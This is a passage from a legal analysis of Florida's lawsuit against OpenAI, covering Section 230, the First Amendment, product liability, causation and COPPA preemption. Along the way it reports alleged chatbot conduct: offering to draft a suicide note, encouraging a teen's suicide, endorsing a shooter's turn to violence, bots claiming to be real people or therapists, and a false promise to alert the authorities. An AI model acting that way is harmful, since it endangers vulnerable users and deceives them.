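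The definition of a provider of information is a difficulty for OpenAI because it includes anyone responsible even "in part" for creating or developing the information. OpenAI could argue that ChatGPT only rearranges information from others, much as a search engine does, because it was trained on text other people wrote and responds to what a user types. That argument is plausible when ChatGPT quotes a web page, but much less plausible for its alleged offer to draft a suicide note for Adam Raine, because nobody else had written that offer.

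Supreme Court Justice Neil Gorsuch made a similar point in February 2023, during arguments in a case about YouTube's recommendations. He suggested that Section 230 would not protect an AI that composes poetry or polemics, because doing so goes beyond choosing and digesting other people's content. The court decided the case without interpreting Section 230.

Garcia did not settle the question either, since none of the holdings Rinkerman lists from it concerns Section 230. No appeals court appears to have decided whether the law covers a chatbot's own replies. But the definition favors Florida, and OpenAI would probably lose on any reply ChatGPT composed itself.

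Even if OpenAI won, Florida could still sue over the company's advertising. OpenAI itself said that ChatGPT "helps keep teens safe by default", so it cannot attribute that statement to another provider.

New Mexico has shown that a state can win large sums from a technology company under state law. It obtained a $375 million jury penalty against Meta and, in August 2026, an order for a further $567 million to address a public nuisance, according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT*. Meta mostly hosts what other people post, so it has a better claim to Section 230 protection than OpenAI does. Florida also alleges a public nuisance, but would have to prove it on quite different facts.

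### The First Amendment

The First Amendment stops the government, including a court applying state law, from punishing most speech. Exceptions include fraud, incitement and misleading advertising. If the First Amendment covers ChatGPT's replies, Florida will have to show that an exception applies to the replies it complains about or meet a demanding test.

Setzer had become attached to a chatbot that imitated the *Game of Thrones* character Daenerys Targaryen. Shortly before he died, he asked the bot what would happen if he came home to her right away, and it encouraged him to. Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment barred the lawsuit. The company compared the case to earlier lawsuits over suicides blamed on Ozzy Osbourne's song "Suicide Solution" and the game Dungeons and Dragons, Courthouse News reported.

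Conway held that the company could assert its users' right to receive speech, but she was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage". The case could therefore continue, and the company could raise the argument again after both sides had gathered evidence. MTSU's First Amendment website reported that the developers' lawyers had warned of a "chilling effect" on the AI industry if chatbots were denied protection.

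The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free speech group, disagreed strongly with the second ruling. It argued in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) that assembling words into a coherent message is the essence of speech, whatever technology is used. Goldman was just as critical in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*. He thought the judge could reasonably have asked who was speaking, but he considered words strung together to be speech by definition.

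Goldman and FIRE are right that the replies consist of meaningful words that readers can have an interest in receiving. It is less obvious that a company expresses anything when software writes a reply that no employee has chosen or read. Justice Amy Coney Barrett raised a similar doubt in a 2024 case about social media, asking whether a platform still makes an expressive choice if it leaves decisions to an AI. Conway relied partly on this passage, but Goldman points out that it came from a separate opinion and is not binding law.

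Character Technologies had emphasized its users' right to listen, which let it avoid saying who wrote the bot's words. Goldman thought this gave up some of its best arguments, and he was uncomfortable defending a listener's right when the listener had allegedly become addicted and killed himself. OpenAI faces the same choice, because the more firmly it claims ChatGPT's replies as its own speech, the harder it is to argue under Section 230 that they came from someone else. A federal appeals court applied this reasoning to TikTok in 2024, holding that the app's recommendations were its own speech and that Section 230 therefore did not protect them.

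No higher court reviewed Conway's ruling. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* explains that a defendant in federal court usually cannot appeal immediately when a judge refuses to dismiss a case. In July 2025, Conway denied the company's request for an exception. The parties announced a settlement in January 2026, on largely undisclosed terms. The judge in Highlands County can still find her decision persuasive but does not have to follow it.

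No later decision appears to have settled whether a chatbot's output is speech. The question has come up again in Joshi's suit, where she argues that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI, Law360 reported. A ruling could also come in Kentucky's suit against Character Technologies, which Bloomberg Law reported was filed in January 2026.

### Which of Florida's claims depend on speech

The state's claims about advertising are the safest, because the First Amendment does not protect misleading advertisements. If OpenAI told parents that ChatGPT was safe for teenagers and it was not, Florida can punish OpenAI for saying so without asking a court to regulate ChatGPT's replies.

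Florida's claims about ChatGPT's replies are riskier. Speech that knowingly helps a criminal can lose First Amendment protection, and in 1997 a federal appeals court let families sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers. But that publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the case, that it intended criminals to use the book. OpenAI has made no such concession, and as with the criminal investigation, no public evidence shows that anyone at the company wanted to help Ikner.

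The state's case is weakest where it challenges ChatGPT's style. In the June complaint, the Florida Attorney General's Office alleged that first-person pronouns and emotional language falsely suggest that ChatGPT has human characteristics. Stan reported that in September the office asked the court to stop ChatGPT from using them. Conway accepted a similar FDUTPA claim in Garcia, but the facts there were much more favorable to the plaintiff. Some of Character.AI's bots allegedly insisted that they were real people, and others had labels such as "Psychologist" and "Therapist". Goldman thought even those bots' claims about themselves were part of the entertainment rather than marketing.

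An order barring ChatGPT from writing "I" would restrict its wording even in conversations with adults who know it is software. A judge could instead reduce the risk of deception by requiring regular reminders that the user is talking to a machine, which would restrict much less speech. OpenAI could cite that alternative to argue that Florida is asking for too much.

### Product or service

Strict liability lets a person injured by a defective product recover damages without proving that the maker was careless. It applies to products, so if ChatGPT is only a service, Florida will probably lose its counts for defective design and failure to warn.

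Courts have long refused to treat ideas as products. In 1991 a federal appeals court rejected a strict liability claim by two people who became seriously ill after relying on a book about wild mushrooms. The judges treated the information in the book as separate from its paper and binding. They also suggested that software might be a product if it failed to work as designed, so both sides could cite the decision in a case about ChatGPT.

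According to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*, OpenAI has argued in three FSU suits that ChatGPT cannot be a product, much less a defective one. OpenAI takes the same position in the coordinated California cases.

Conway divided the issue in Garcia. She held that Character.AI was a product for claims about defects in the app, such as missing age checks, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in it. Goldman gave three objections:

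- Designing an app is itself a form of expression.
- Nobody can describe the app's defects without describing what it says to users.
- The First Amendment prevents the government from requiring age checks online, so an app cannot be defective for lacking them.

The third obstacle, the ban on laws requiring age checks, is no longer as absolute as Goldman described it. In June 2025, the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornographic websites. The decision does not establish that a state can require them for a general-purpose chatbot.

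His second objection is a serious problem for Florida. The state alleges that ordinary consumers would not expect a chatbot to "proactively provide suggestions about self-harm or violence". That is a complaint about what ChatGPT writes, so Conway's distinction seems to rule it out. The state could complain about a missing filter instead, but a judge would still have to look at ChatGPT's replies to decide whether the lack of a filter was a defect. Claims about age checks and the default memory setting are easier to separate from particular replies, so the state should rely on those more.

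Florida calls ChatGPT a "product" in the strict liability counts but an "online service" in its description of the chatbot and its children's privacy count. It cannot drop the "online service" label, because COPPA, the federal children's privacy law, applies to websites and online services. The labels are compatible, since a product can come with a service, as a car does with a navigation subscription, but OpenAI will quote the passages side by side.

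If a court ruled that ChatGPT is not a product, the state could still pursue its negligence counts, which do not depend on that question, and its claims under the Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act (FDUTPA), which covers services as well as goods.

### Crime and suicide as a break in the chain

To win damages for negligence or a defective product, Florida must show that OpenAI's conduct was a "proximate cause" of the harm, meaning a cause close enough for the law to hold the company responsible. Another person's later act can break that causal link, but under Florida law a foreseeable act normally does not. For example, a landlord who ignores a broken lock after several burglaries can be liable for the next one, even though the burglar chose to commit it.

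In Joshi's suit, OpenAI argued that it could not have known what the shooter planned. It has also argued that it is not liable when someone uses factual information to commit a crime. The state says that violence and death were foreseeable results of releasing ChatGPT without enough care.

The two sides are arguing about foreseeability at different levels of detail. Anyone running a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users can foresee that some of them will ask for help with crimes, and OpenAI warned of this in its 2023 technical report. It would have been harder to foresee that Phoenix Ikner would attack the FSU student union.

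The Florida Supreme Court separated duty of care from proximate cause in a 1992 case about a buried power cable. A court first decides whether the defendant owed a duty by asking whether it created a general kind of risk. Proximate cause comes later and depends much more on the facts of the particular injury. Conway's ruling in Garcia helps Florida argue that OpenAI owed a duty, because she held that releasing Character.AI had created a foreseeable risk that the defendants could control, but the ruling doesn't prove that any particular ChatGPT conversation led to a death.

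The state offers little support for its causation allegations. It says that OpenAI's breach of duty was a proximate cause of the damage and that the harms were foreseeable "in light of the Defendants' breach of their duties". This reasoning is backwards, because courts judge foreseeability by what a company knew or should have known beforehand. Evidence of Ikner's questions that morning would be far more useful, because it could show that the warning signs were specific and that ChatGPT kept answering.

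Joshi makes a stronger causal claim than the state's theory about information requires. According to Rinkerman, Joshi alleges that ChatGPT endorsed Ikner's view of himself as sane and rational and helped convince him that change can require violence. If she can prove this, OpenAI's point about public information will matter much less, because she would be blaming ChatGPT for his decision to attack, not only for helping with the details.

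OpenAI also denies that it had a duty to warn anyone. Florida precedent gives it some support. In 1991 a state appeals court refused to hold that a psychiatrist had to warn a patient's intended victim, although the legislature has since required some mental health professionals to alert the police to specific threats. A chatbot company has a weaker relationship with its users than a psychiatrist has with a patient. But the state can argue that OpenAI's failure came earlier, when ChatGPT answered questions it should have refused.

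Courts have traditionally treated suicide as the person's own act, which breaks the chain of causation unless the defendant had a special duty. In 2016 the Florida Supreme Court let a patient's family continue suing her primary care doctor over her suicide because he had a duty to treat her properly. OpenAI will argue that it had no such duty because ChatGPT is not a doctor. Joshua Enneking's case might be different because ChatGPT allegedly told him it would alert the authorities, and someone who takes on a protective task can owe a duty to carry it out carefully. It is uncertain whether a court would treat a chatbot's inaccurate statement as OpenAI taking on that task.

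None of this would stop Florida from seeking civil penalties over deceptive advertising, which do not depend on proof that ChatGPT caused a death.

### Federal preemption

Under the doctrine of preemption, a valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law. A presidential order can override state law only if Congress has given the president the power to do so.

President Trump's December 2025 order targeted state laws that regulate AI. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court, and states that kept them could lose some federal funding. FDUTPA is not an obvious target, since it is a general law passed in 1973. The order also directed officials to draft a national AI law for Congress that should not override state child safety protections, and much of Florida's case concerns children.

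A more relevant part of the order told the Federal Trade Commission to issue a policy statement explaining when the federal ban on deception overrides state laws that require AI models to alter truthful output. OpenAI could try to use this against Florida's request to change how ChatGPT writes. But a policy statement does not have the force of a statute, and Florida mainly demands that OpenAI stop making false claims.

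The White House followed the order with recommendations to Congress in March 2026. Rinkerman quotes them as calling for a federal framework to "prevent a fragmented patchwork of state regulations". Congress does not appear to have passed a law that displaces general consumer statutes like FDUTPA, and there is no public sign that the Justice Department has tried to stop Florida's lawsuit.

COPPA is a bigger obstacle because it is a statute with its own preemption clause, which bars states from imposing liability "inconsistent" with its rules on children's data. When OpenAI moved the case to federal court on July 2, it argued that the children's privacy count brought the whole suit under federal jurisdiction. It later opposed Florida's request to return the case to state court, arguing that applying COPPA to AI research services was a novel question, according to Tom's Hardware. Mealey's reported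 a September ruling that settled only which court would hear the case, so OpenAI can still argue that the preemption clause blocks the count.

In a case about Google's tracking of children on YouTube, a federal appeals court in California held that a state claim is not inconsistent with the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) if it punishes the same conduct that COPPA forbids. Florida's count largely follows COPPA, so it would probably survive under that reasoning, although the decision does not bind Florida's courts.

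The order Florida wants is more vulnerable because it leaves out COPPA's actual-knowledge condition. OpenAI could argue that Florida would punish it for collecting data that COPPA lets it collect. The judge could solve this by adding the condition, but the order would then do little about children who lie about their age.
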